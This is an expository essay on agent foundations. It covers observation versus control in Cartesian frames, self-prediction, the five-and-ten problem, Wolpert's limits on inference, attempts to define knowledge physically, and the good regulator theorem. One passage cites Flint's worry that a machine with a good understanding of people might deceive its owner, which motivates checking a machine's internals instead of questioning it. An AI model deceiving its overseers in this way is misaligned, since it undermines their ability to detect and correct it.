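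Suppose a world is specified by which door leads out and which door the agent opens. An agent whose only options are "open left" and "open right" controls which door it opens, but it can neither ensure nor prevent its escape. An agent that observes which door leads out has two more options, "open the correct door" and "open the wrong door", so it also controls whether it escapes. Observing one fact can therefore give an agent control over another. Garrabrant's own example is an agent that controls whether its umbrella matches the weather once it can see the weather.

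To prove that S cannot be both observable and controllable, let a₁ be an option that ensures S, a₀ an option that prevents it, and e any environment option.

1. If S is observable, the agent has an option a that acts like a₀ when S holds and like a₁ when it does not.
2. If a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, which is outside S.
3. If a·e is outside S, then a·e = a₁·e, which is in S.
4. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such option, and S is not observable.

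No agent can follow a policy of preventing a fact if it holds and ensuring it if it does not. Garrabrant proves the slightly stronger result that if S is observable, then in each column either every world is in S or none is. So an agent that can affect a fact in even one circumstance does not fully observe it.

Suppose one person watches a lamp from across the street and writes down whether it is lit, while another operates its switch. The first person observes whether the lamp is lit, because she can make her note depend on it in any way she likes, but nothing she writes affects the lamp. The second person controls whether the lamp is lit. To observe this in the same frame as well, he would need a way to leave the lamp dark if it is lit and lit if it is dark, which is impossible.

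He can see the lamp, but "observe" has a technical meaning here. A bystander with only one option counts as observing everything, because choosing an option based on any fact always means choosing the same one. In another of Garrabrant's examples, an agent observes whether a meteor strikes before the agent is born. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that when we describe an agent by its choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever those choices can depend on. An agent can therefore observe a fact in this sense without knowing it, even in the thin sense of knowledge that logicians use.

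### Controlling a fact and observing it later

The person with the switch can control the lamp at one time and observe it at another. At eight o'clock he decides whether the lamp will be lit at nine. At nine he can look at it and decide whether to read. These are different decisions, so they need different frames.

*Time in Cartesian Frames* gives an example in which Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second and Yosef picks the third. At the start Yosef has eight options, because he can choose either first digit and has four ways of making the third digit depend on the second. He controls the first digit. He doesn't observe the second, because he can't make his first digit depend on it. Once he has picked the first digit, we can treat it as part of the environment. In this new frame he has 16 options, one for each way of making the third digit depend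 on the first two, and he observes both. In general, as an agent's past choices move into its environment, it can only lose control of facts and gain the ability to observe them.

Whether an agent can observe a fact also depends on how much detail the worlds include. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* describes an AI system that has to say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, or answer without thinking and stay cool. Suppose the worlds include its temperature. To observe whether the number is prime, the system would need an option that says "prime" for prime numbers and "not prime" for the rest, while staying cool in both cases. It has no such option, because it can't tell the numbers apart without heating up. If the worlds leave out temperature, the system does observe whether the number is prime.

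However, leaving out details never makes a controllable fact observable. If both the detailed and the less detailed description can express a fact, the agent controls it in both or in neither, and the theorem applies to both. The theorem therefore limits any agent that a frame can describe. Which facts an agent observes or controls depends on when the frame starts, what counts as part of the agent, and sometimes how detailed the worlds are.

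### Predicting one's own choice

While an agent is deciding which door to open, it controls which door it will open, so by the theorem it can't make its decision depend on that fact. The agent might still assign a probability to opening each door. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny this, holding that a person can't coherently assign probabilities to the options she is choosing among. Their thesis is known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines two arguments for this thesis.

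One argument assumes that a person's probability for something is tied to the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee, and would need more than 10 pence to give up tea. If a bet costs £9 and pays £10 if she drinks coffee, she should take it and drink coffee, since she makes a pound. But she should refuse a bet that costs 1 penny and pays 6 pence if she drinks coffee, because a gain of 5 pence isn't worth giving up tea. Her choices depend on the net gain, not on the odds. If they reflected a probability that she will drink coffee, the first would imply that it was at least 0.9 and the second that it was at most one sixth.

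Bets can't measure her probability because the bet itself gives her a new reason to drink coffee. She may still have a probability, just as a drop of water has a temperature even if a warm thermometer would heat the drop too much to measure it.

The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless. To calculate the expected utility of tea, the woman needs to know the probability of each result of drinking tea, not the probability that she will drink it. Critics can reply that people often need to predict their own choices. Someone deciding whether to join a gym, for example, should consider how likely she is to go. But Spohn and Levi can accept this example, because she is not yet deciding whether to go on any particular day.

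Rabinowicz concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the thesis that it does. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests many uses for probabilities of one's own options. He also objects that the thesis implausibly implies that a person has a probability for her choice until she starts deliberating and then loses it. It also seems odd that she should know less about her own mind than an observer does. Liu and Price (2018) do not find this odd. In their view, a person who reflects on her own present attitudes attends to what those attitudes are about. If someone asks what she intends to do, she considers what to do rather than studying herself as an observer would.

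The decision theorist James Joyce takes a position between these. He thinks a deliberating agent can have beliefs about what she will do, but that if she regards herself as free, she need not fit them to her earlier evidence, because her decision can make them true. He therefore rejects the claim that she has no probabilities for her own choices, but agrees with Spohn and Levi that she need not predict her choice from her past behavior.

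A person can predict an action without deciding on it. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists control a volunteer's thoughts and behavior through a chip in his brain, and tell him that they will make him go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, so he predicts that he will go, but he hasn't decided to. If he had decided, he would also have a view of his future, but it would rest on his reasons for walking rather than on evidence that he would walk. This supports a weaker thesis than Spohn and Levi's: a person may have a probability for her choice, but that probability can't replace her decision.

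Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it doesn't choose at random. The claim is most plausible when the agent hears the prediction. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that if an agent does the opposite of whatever prediction it hears, an accurate predictor can't tell it the prediction. This limits only what the predictor can announce, since it might still always be right if it stays silent. If an agent would instead fulfill either of two predictions it hears, the predictor can control its action by choosing which one to announce.

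### The five-and-ten problem

In Demski and Garrabrant's work, an agent is part of the environment it reasons about, so it might work out its own action from its own program. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will not take the $10, it can't calculate the expected utility of taking it by the usual formula for conditional probability. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 if P(A) is zero.

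An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can go wrong more dramatically. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and the code of its simple universe, in which it chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and keeps the one it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

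With a long enough search, the program takes the $5, though it seems that it should take the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If P is provable, the search will find a proof, and the program will take the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

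None of these steps contains a logical error, and more time to think would not help. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the example is somewhat rigged, because the program takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 otherwise. A program that compared the payoffs in the first proof it found would take the $10 here. But if the universe's code were harder to analyze, the shortest proof could be misleading, like the proof of P.

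One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at times it can't predict, so that it learns what happens. This often works, but an action can have different results when it is unexpected. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read his program. A rare, random theft might not count against him, but a policy of stealing would. If he learned about theft only from his random experiments, he would overestimate the results of stealing regularly.

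The five-and-ten problem therefore affects only agents that use a particular method to work out what would happen if they acted differently. A program that tried 5 and then 10 in place of its own output would take the $10, but it would need to know which parts of the universe counted as its output, which is unclear if the universe contains copies of it. Cartesian frames don't solve this problem, because the table already gives a result for every option. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, treat the agent's free choice among its options as their most basic assumption.

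### Two devices that predict each other

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a limit on prediction that doesn't depend on how a device reasons. Wolpert starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* has a setup X, which includes the question someone puts to it, and a conclusion Y, which is +1 for yes or −1 for no. It can *infer* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does it have this value?" in every history with that setup.

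No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would have to correctly answer the question "Is your answer to this question no?", and neither yes nor no is correct.

Two devices also cannot both infer each other's conclusions if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose they could. Then some setup of the first device would guarantee that it outputs yes exactly when the second does, so that Y₁ = Y₂. Some setup of the second would guarantee that it outputs yes exactly when the first outputs no, so that Y₂ = −Y₁. Because the two setups are compatible, both equations hold in some history, and Y₁ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

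The theorem covers observation and memory as well as prediction, and it holds however powerful the devices are and whether or not physics is deterministic. Giving a device more time does not help, even if it answers after the event. But one device may infer the other, and both may infer many things about the rest of the world. If setting up one device restricts how the other can be set up, each may even infer the other's conclusion. Wolpert rules this out only for a stronger kind of inference, in which a device can also force the other into any chosen setup while inferring its conclusion.

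Dropping the guarantee and allowing mistakes helps only a little. With the two setups in the proof, exactly one device is right in each history, because one is right when their conclusions match and the other when they differ. If the first device is right 90 per cent of the time, the second is right only 10 per cent.

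## What makes a physical state count as knowledge

Theorems about observation, control and prediction take an agent and its set of internal states as given. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, assumes neither and asks what would show that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system, such as a sealed shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. A good answer would not presuppose that the region contains an agent.

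In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) writes that if his robot vacuum cleaner had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, he might want to switch it off, whether or not it had acted on that understanding. He could not rely on questioning it, because a machine that understood people well might deceive him. He therefore looks for a definition of knowledge that someone could apply by examining the machine's insides, but he rejects all four that he tries.

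### Resemblance and correlation

The simplest proposal, that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to resemble its surroundings, covers only some cases. When sailors chart a coast on parchment, the lines gradually take on the shape of the shoreline. But a computer can store the same chart in memory cells that look nothing like a coast. The file is a map of this coast because a different coast would have left the memory in a different state, so nobody could find the map by examining the memory at a single moment.

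Mutual information avoids this problem because it depends only on how the states of two things vary together. One could measure it by setting up the container many times with its contents in different places and recording the state of the region each time. But by this standard, almost any physical state would count as knowledge. Flint argues that light reflected from the Earth alters the surface of a rock in orbit, giving the rock an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs at the subatomic level. It seems absurd to say that the rock therefore knows about human affairs.

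The rock may carry less information about any particular fact than this suggests. If a mark depends on both a reflected photon and unpredictable background radiation, we may learn almost nothing about the photon alone from the mark, just as we can't work out how the first of two fair coins landed from knowing only whether they match. But the mark still carries information about the photon and the radiation together, so the rock shares a great deal of information with its environment as a whole.

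One commenter on Flint's post, duck_master, accepts that the rock has knowledge if we consider it in quantum detail. Another, TAG, asks how knowledge could then ever be absent. Duck_master replies that a thing still lacks knowledge of a fact if nothing about the thing is related to that fact. This is consistent, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a vacuum cleaner is a cause for concern.

### Digital layers

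The next proposal, in *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, ignores differences too fine to affect how a machine works. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, which engineers group into "high" and "low". If we know the group for every cell in a computer, we can predict each cell's next group without knowing where any electron is. Flint calls a grouping with this property a *digital abstraction layer*, and calls the groups high-level configurations. He then defines a region's knowledge as the mutual information between its high-level configuration and the low-level configuration of the whole system. Under this definition, the faint marks that stray photons leave on a rock no longer count as knowledge.

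A commenter found a flaw in the formula, and Flint conceded it. The whole system includes the region, so its low-level configuration Z fixes the region's high-level configuration f(Z). Therefore

I(f(Z); Z) = H(f(Z)) − H(f(Z) | Z) = H(f(Z)),

because no uncertainty about f(Z) remains once we know Z. The formula measures only how unpredictable the memory is, and a computer that filled its memory with random digits would get the highest score. We can repair it by comparing the region with everything outside it.

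Flint's own counterexample also defeats the repaired version. A computer that saves every image from a camera has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that uses the same images to build a model. If the second computer then deletes the images, it will usually have less. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem that processing data cannot increase its mutual information with the source. Mutual information therefore doesn't explain why Flint would be mildly concerned to find that his vacuum cleaner stored its sensor data, but much more concerned to find that it had derived models of human psychology from that data.

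He concludes that information is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. Without information, a system could fit its actions to a fact only by luck, but a system that has the information may be unable to use it or may never do so.

### The kidnapped go-kart

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint considers defining knowledge by its effect on what a system does. His first example is a computer searching for a satellite. It combines faint radio signals into an estimate of the satellite's position, but it has only enough power to transmit one message. At the start, its chance of eventually reaching the satellite is about the same wherever the satellite is. Just before it transmits, its chance is high if the satellite is at the estimated position and low otherwise.

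Flint thinks knowledge makes an agent less robust because the agent commits to what it knows. He imagines someone from an isolated community who learns to use a search engine. She can now find food, housing and health care much more easily, but she would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers.

This suggests a test in which an agent operates in one environment for a while and is then "kidnapped", meaning moved to a similar environment. The test compares the agent's performance there with how it would have performed if it had been there from the start. The agent has knowledge of its original environment to the extent that kidnapping makes its performance systematically worse.

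Suppose a go-kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of each turn and plan its steering. As it enters a right-hand turn, we freeze the world and replace the turn with a left-hand one. The go-kart takes the turn badly because it is already steering right and needs several observations to detect the change. It would have done better if it had approached a left-hand turn normally. The go-kart described earlier, which steers by bumping into walls, does equally well in both cases, even though it records sensor data on its hard drive. By this test, only the go-kart that uses its observations to plan has knowledge, as Flint intended.

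The same test applies to the corridor with two doors. Suppose an agent listens once, which gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time, and someone then secretly swaps the doors. The agent now escapes 15 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent if the doors had been that way from the start, so the loss is 0.70. The loss is 1 for an agent that had learned for certain which door led out, and zero for an agent that heard nothing or never used what it heard.

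The test has two problems that Flint does not discuss. It misses knowledge that is equally useful in both environments. An agent that learned to steer on one course would have learned the same thing on the other, so kidnapping would not reveal this skill unless the new environment had different laws of physics. The test can also count damage as knowledge, because a go-kart that punctured a tire on the first course will do worse on the second than one that started there.

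Flint's own counterexample is a ship whose crew accurately map a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone has used or copied the map, so no action ever depends on it, and by this test there was no knowledge. Yet anyone who boarded the ship before it sank could have watched the crew make the map. A commenter called Pattern sees no difficulty, since people often acquire information and then die. Flint replies that his definition must allow for knowledge nobody acts on, because he wants to detect knowledge in a machine before the machine acts. He also doesn't think it matters whether the crew could have survived. He would still say the ship accumulated knowledge that was then lost, even if it had been sailing into a storm that was certain to destroy it.

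### Possible readers

One reader objects that Flint treats the map and the go-kart's hard drive inconsistently. If the map contains knowledge because someone could have boarded the ship and read it, the hard drive does too, because someone could remove it and read the data. The reader suggests that the two differ in the amount of computation needed to use them. A navigator can steer by a map almost at once, but someone with the sensor data must first work out the shape of the track.

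Another reply defines knowledge relative to a possible user. A parchment contains knowledge of a coastline for a helmsman to the extent that he can make his steering depend on the coastline by looking only at the parchment. Ten thousand hours of video taken from ships would also contain knowledge of the coastline, but less, because he could not steer by the video until he had analyzed it. The commenter noted a remaining difficulty with this definition, since a helmsman on the other side of the world has no use for the parchment. It seems best to ask what the helmsman could do if he wanted to sail along that coast.

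Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to measure this. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply. Each rule f takes some data X and gives a probability for each value of Y. The reader's uncertainty after seeing X is

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) for any f in V,

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

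I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule, but it can be much less if V is limited. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them.

Suppose a note in the corridor has two marks, each a cross or a circle. The marks match if the left door leads out and differ if the right one does. Whichever door leads out, each mark is equally likely to be a cross or a circle. The note carries one bit about the doors. An agent that can compare the marks can use the whole bit, but an agent that can read only one mark can use none of it. If someone compares the marks and writes "left" or "right" underneath, the second agent's usable information rises from zero to one bit, although the mutual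 information between the note and the doors stays the same. Xu and colleagues describe such computation as creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that it only makes existing information more usable, so it does not violate the data processing inequality.

This explains why a model can be more useful than the recordings it came from, and helps explain why some simpler measures fail. Chloe Thompson, commenting on Flint's first post, suggested measuring how much a region's state shortens the shortest computer program that outputs the fact in question. She withdrew the suggestion when she realized that a program's length doesn't determine how long it takes to run. A short program might need years of computation to extract a coastline from the video. Duck_master proposed that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough. Flint replied that a few notches in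 a piece of wood can record the path of the moon very simply, but give a reader far less power than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, which the reader can use to answer many more questions.

Flint resists making knowledge depend on a reader. He asks whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode. But a quantity can be relative to a reader and still be objective. How much a reader with given abilities can learn from an object in a year is a physical fact. Many kinds of reader would learn a lot from the artifact, and nearly all would learn almost nothing from the rock.

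The more serious problem is that we have to specify the reader, so we cannot start with bare physics as Flint hoped. This may not matter much for his practical purpose. For the vacuum cleaner, the relevant reader is the machine's own control system, and the question is whether that system could use a model of psychology if that would serve its goal.

### Success semantics

Usable information measures how well a reader could predict something, but not what a state represents or whether it represents it correctly. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that we could settle this by looking at the actions a state causes. Suppose a chicken avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so we might call the avoidance a belief that they are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed this idea into *success semantics*, according to which a belief's truth condition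 is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes together with a desire will fulfill that desire.

If an agent in the corridor wants to get out and a state makes it open the left door, the action succeeds when the left door leads out. The state is therefore a belief that the left door leads out, and the belief is false if the right door leads out instead. Unlike mutual information, this account allows for error.

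One objection is that an action can fail for reasons unrelated to the belief behind it. The left door might lead out but have a jammed hinge. If a true belief guarantees success, then either the agent's belief about the door was false or the agent had another false belief, about the hinge. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* accepts something like the second answer. It argues that a whole set of beliefs guarantees success, and that most of them are implicit. An implicit belief is one the agent has not formed but would be justified in forming. This may work for a person who has opened many doors, but it is harder to apply to a ten-line program. For the program, we would probably have to say that the belief guarantees success only in normal circumstances, and then say which circumstances are normal.

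Partial beliefs raise another difficulty. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, who believes a proposition p with a strength of only 0.5. Someone offers her a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs her nothing otherwise. She wants money, so she may well accept. Her action succeeds if p is false, so the theory seems to imply that her partial belief in p is a belief that p is false. One could reply by considering what she would do if she were certain of p, but we would then need another way to tell which certainty her partial belief corresponds to.

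The theory also explains beliefs by means of desires, so it needs an independent account of what a desire is for. According to Chandler, Whyte answers that fulfilling a desire typically extinguishes it and reinforces the action that fulfilled it. Eating, for instance, ends hunger and makes an animal more likely to look for food in the same place next time. Many desires don't fit this pattern. Whyte defines what they are for through the truth conditions of beliefs, which he defines through the basic desires that do fit it. Chandler argues that this last strategy fails. Others have revised the theory to meet objections, but González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that two prominent revisions have "seemingly decisive flaws".

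Even a successful version would specify only when a belief is true. It would not distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess, which Gettier cases show is difficult.

### Scrambling what a system knows

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) uses survival in place of desires. It defines *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. To measure it, a scientist chooses a system X, an environment Y, a length of time τ and a probability distribution over their starting states. She then breaks some of the correlations between X and Y and calculates how this affects X's survival.

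Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well the system fares, or its *viability*, by the negative of the entropy of its state at time τ. They cite an estimate that for every arrangement of its atoms in which an *E. coli* bacterium is alive, there are about 2 to the power of 46 million in which it is not. So if the bacterium's state is very uncertain, it is almost certainly dead. But low entropy does not guarantee survival, just as it did not guarantee a controller's success.

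To scramble the correlations, the scientist puts the environment's states into groups, using a function φ, and lets the system's starting state depend only on the group. The amount of semantic information is then

S = min I_φ(X₀; Y₀), over all φ that leave viability at time τ unchanged,

where I_φ is the mutual information that remains after scrambling. In other words, she removes as many bits as she can without affecting the system's survival and counts those that are left.

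Their main example is an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows which, so it has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It moves toward the food, eats as soon as it is within one location of it, and dies if it goes too long without eating. When the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it does not matter which of the three it has in memory. We can therefore group those locations together without reducing its chance of survival. The groups have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and

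S = 2 × (1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits.

If we scrambled these bits too, the agent would head for a random location. It would miss the food whenever the food was at one end (probability 2/5) and the agent's target was not on that side (probability 3/5), which would happen 24 per cent of the time.

The method resembles Flint's kidnapping. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If we move them to random surroundings, they can't find their stores and are more likely to die. Scrambling also lets us measure how many bits affect survival and identify which ones. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies the method to a simulated forager whose sensor can be made noisier. Up to a threshold, extra noise removes information without affecting survival. Beyond that threshold, every lost bit affects survival.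 The method can also detect information that a system misuses. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if we scrambled what it sensed.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist still has to choose the viability function. They defend using survival by arguing that an agent must usually continue to exist to achieve anything else. That makes survival a reasonable minimum, but much knowledge has no bearing on it. By this measure, an astronomer's knowledge of a distant galaxy would consist almost entirely of meaningless bits, even if it let her point a telescope exactly at it. To study capacity in general, one could keep the scrambling but measure success at the task of interest instead of survival.

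### A rock, an archive, a map and a thermostat

The table applies each account to four objects. The thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The map is the one on the ship that sinks.

| Account | Rock in orbit | Digital video archive | Unused map | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | None | None | Yes | None |
| Mutual information | A great deal | A great deal | Yes | A little |
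| Digital layers (repaired) | None from stray photons | A great deal | Yes, if its lines count as a layer | At most one bit from the switch |
| Kidnapping test | None | None | None | Almost none |
| Usable information | Almost none for ordinary readers | Some, and more for a reader with time to analyze it | A great deal for a navigator | Whether the room is cold |
| Success semantics | No belief | No belief | No belief | A belief only if it has a desire |
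| Semantic information | Almost none | None for the archive alone | None if the ship sinks regardless | None for the thermostat alone |

The usable information criterion classifies the first three objects most plausibly. It distinguishes the map from the rock even if no one has used the map, and it allows the archive to become more useful as someone analyzes it.

The thermostat is a harder case because it acts on its information but hardly stores any. If we moved it from a cold house to a warm one, it would leave the heating on for a few minutes until the strip warmed up, so kidnapping would make only a slight difference. Under success semantics, its closed switch is a belief that the room is too cold if we also credit it with a desire for warmth. It is debatable whether such a belief is more than an observer's description. Its semantic information depends on where we draw the boundary of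 the system. A thermostat that switched at random would probably last as long as a working one, but the pipes in the house might freeze and burst in a cold winter.

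## Whether a good controller must contain a model

A thermostat keeps a room at a fairly steady temperature, although nothing inside it looks like a model of the room. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that the best regulators need a model of what they regulate, a result now famous as the good regulator theorem. If they were right, an engineer who wants to control the air traffic around a city must first model that traffic, and a brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive. Others had already suggested both ideas, but Conant and Ashby wanted to show that modeling is necessary.

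### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a system in state S, a regulator that takes action R, and an outcome Z that S and R together determine. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. By this standard, a hunter who always missed would score as well as one who always hit.

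Suppose a regulator sees the weather and chooses one of four actions. Half of all days are cold, a quarter are mild and a quarter are hot. The table gives the resulting room temperature.

| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas heater | 20°C | 25°C | 30°C |
| Electric heater | 20°C | 25°C | 30°C |
| Nothing | 15°C | 20°C | 25°C |
| Air conditioner | 10°C | 15°C | 20°C |

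Suppose the regulator does nothing on mild days, runs the air conditioner on hot days, and tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to run the gas heater or do nothing. The room is then at 20°C with probability 0.75 and at 15°C with probability 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the regulator used the heater on 80 per cent of cold days, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy would fall to 0.47 bits. If it used the heater on every cold day, the entropy would be zero.

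This works in general because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. As the regulator shifts probability from one action to another in some state, the entropy follows an arch-shaped curve, which is always lowest at one of its ends. So if a regulator mixes two actions that have different outcomes in the same state, it can always lower the entropy by dropping one of them. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state.

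An optimal regulator may choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, such as turning on the gas heater or the electric heater on a cold day. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without the randomness, the regulator's action is a function of the state, R = h(S), where h assigns one of the heaters to cold days, nothing to mild days and the air conditioner to hot days. Conant and Ashby conclude that the simplest optimal regulator is a model of the system, in the sense that its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping h".

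### Why this is a weak sense of "model"

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematical paper. He objects, among other things, that the proof lets the regulator see the system's full state, S, when it chooses its action. In Conant and Ashby's introductory discussion the regulator receives information about disturbances, but in their calculation it receives S itself. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that can't fully observe the state, such as one that faces two doors and can't tell which leads out.

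His other objection is that h can be trivial. The wire that connects a perfect sensor to the door locks only repeats the state, so h is the identity function and the wire counts as a model. h can also be constant. Suppose the room had a fifth setting that produced 20°C in all weathers. A regulator that always used it would be optimal and have no needless randomness, so it would count as a model of the weather, even though its actions would carry no information about the weather.

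Conant and Ashby recognize that their definition of a model is debatable. They start with a table-top replica of Chartres Cathedral, which everyone would call a model, and move by small steps to a subway map that gets only the connections right, then to mappings that only a mathematician could describe. They find no natural boundary between models and other things. They admit that it might seem possible to make their title true just by adjusting the definitions, but they think the relation they chose is worth stating.

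The theorem also fits the thermostat badly, because a thermostat responds to errors that have already happened. Conant and Ashby consider this an inferior method. They describe a cow whose brain triggers extra heat production when its blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its skin detects the cold before its blood is affected. Unlike a regulator that only responds to errors, one that senses the cause of a disturbance can in principle prevent all variation in the outcome.

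A reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2025 post on a discussion forum, objects that the theorem leaves out most of control theory. It doesn't include time, and the regulator never observes the outcome. The reader adds that a room thermostat regulates temperature "without modelling or learning anything". The author replies that the theorem is a toy model for studying agents and won't help anyone build a better thermostat. That is a reasonable defense of the mathematics, but it gives up the practical lesson that Conant and Ashby drew from it.

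### Adding a memory

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two stages. He first lets the regulator base its action on data, such as a sensor reading, that may not reveal the state. He also has it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. A reading x affects the expected utility of an action only through the *posterior* p(s | x), the probability of each state s given that reading. If two readings lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same problem after both, and responding differently would be needless variation. The simplest optimal regulator's action therefore depends only on the posterior.

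Wentworth wasn't sure that a regulator that minimizes entropy should also choose the same action for two readings with the same posterior. Such a regulator can't treat each reading separately, because even if each reading leads to a certain outcome, the overall outcome is uncertain when the two differ. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that choosing the same action is still optimal, using another concavity argument. As the regulator shifts probability from one action to another, total entropy follows a concave curve, so it is lowest at an endpoint, where both readings get the same action.

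These results concern only behavior. A regulator that computes the posterior and one that looks up its action in a long table can respond identically to every reading. To show that something inside the regulator must correspond to the posterior, Wentworth then considers a regulator that receives data in two rounds. It first receives x, stores some memory m, and loses access to x. It then receives y, which determines the decision problem it faces, and chooses its action from m and y alone. Storing information uses resources, so m should contain as little as possible while still allowing optimal choices.

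Wentworth assumes for simplicity that each combination of x and y has only one optimal response. He also assumes that the possible problems are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, the optimal actions differ for at least one value of y. The proof has three steps.

1. If two values of x lead to the same posterior, they call for the same action for every y.
2. If they lead to different posteriors, some y calls for different actions. The regulator can produce different actions for the same y only if its memories differ, so it must store different values of m.
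3. Since m must contain as little information as possible, the regulator stores the same m whenever the posteriors are the same.

So two values of x produce the same memory if and only if they lead to the same posterior. The memory is equivalent to the posterior, although the theorem does not specify how the regulator encodes it.

Suppose an agent in the corridor has gathered evidence and now believes that the left door leads out, with probability 0.8 in one case and 0.9 in another. If it only has to pick a door, it can store "left" in both cases. But suppose it can also stay put, and that before choosing it will learn the penalty L for opening the wrong door. Opening the correct door is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0. If L is 6, opening the left door has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 in the first case and 0.9 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 in the second. The agent should stay put in the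 first case and open the door in the second, so it has to remember which case it is in. If L could be any positive number, the agent would have to distinguish every pair of probabilities above one half. It would not have to remember the order in which it received its evidence if the order made no difference to the probability.

The theorem needs all of its conditions, but limiting memory matters less than the others. If the agent learned L at the same time as it heard the evidence, it could choose at once and would need no memory. If it always faced the same decision, as a thermostat does, it could store the decision instead of the probability. But if the agent had no reason to limit its memory, only the third step would fail. It might then keep a full recording of what it heard, but by the second step its memory would still determine the posterior. Limiting memory therefore removes surplus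 information and doesn't force the agent to keep anything.

The requirement of perfect performance is the hardest to meet. An agent that stored the same value for probabilities of 0.89 and 0.90 would lose at most 0.05 in any of these problems if it opened the door whenever L was below 8.5. This agent performs almost perfectly, but the proof implies nothing about its memory. One reader of Wentworth's post took it to show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models. The proof does not establish this, because such a network might not be exactly optimal or use as little memory as possible.

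Even when all the conditions hold, the memory might not be a world model in the narrow sense of something that predicts the effects of actions. It contains probabilities for the state, like the belief states of Kaelbling and colleagues. If the state includes only which door leads out, the memory will contain nothing about how doors work. The theorem assumes that the agent responds optimally, but not that m contains the knowledge the agent needs to do so.

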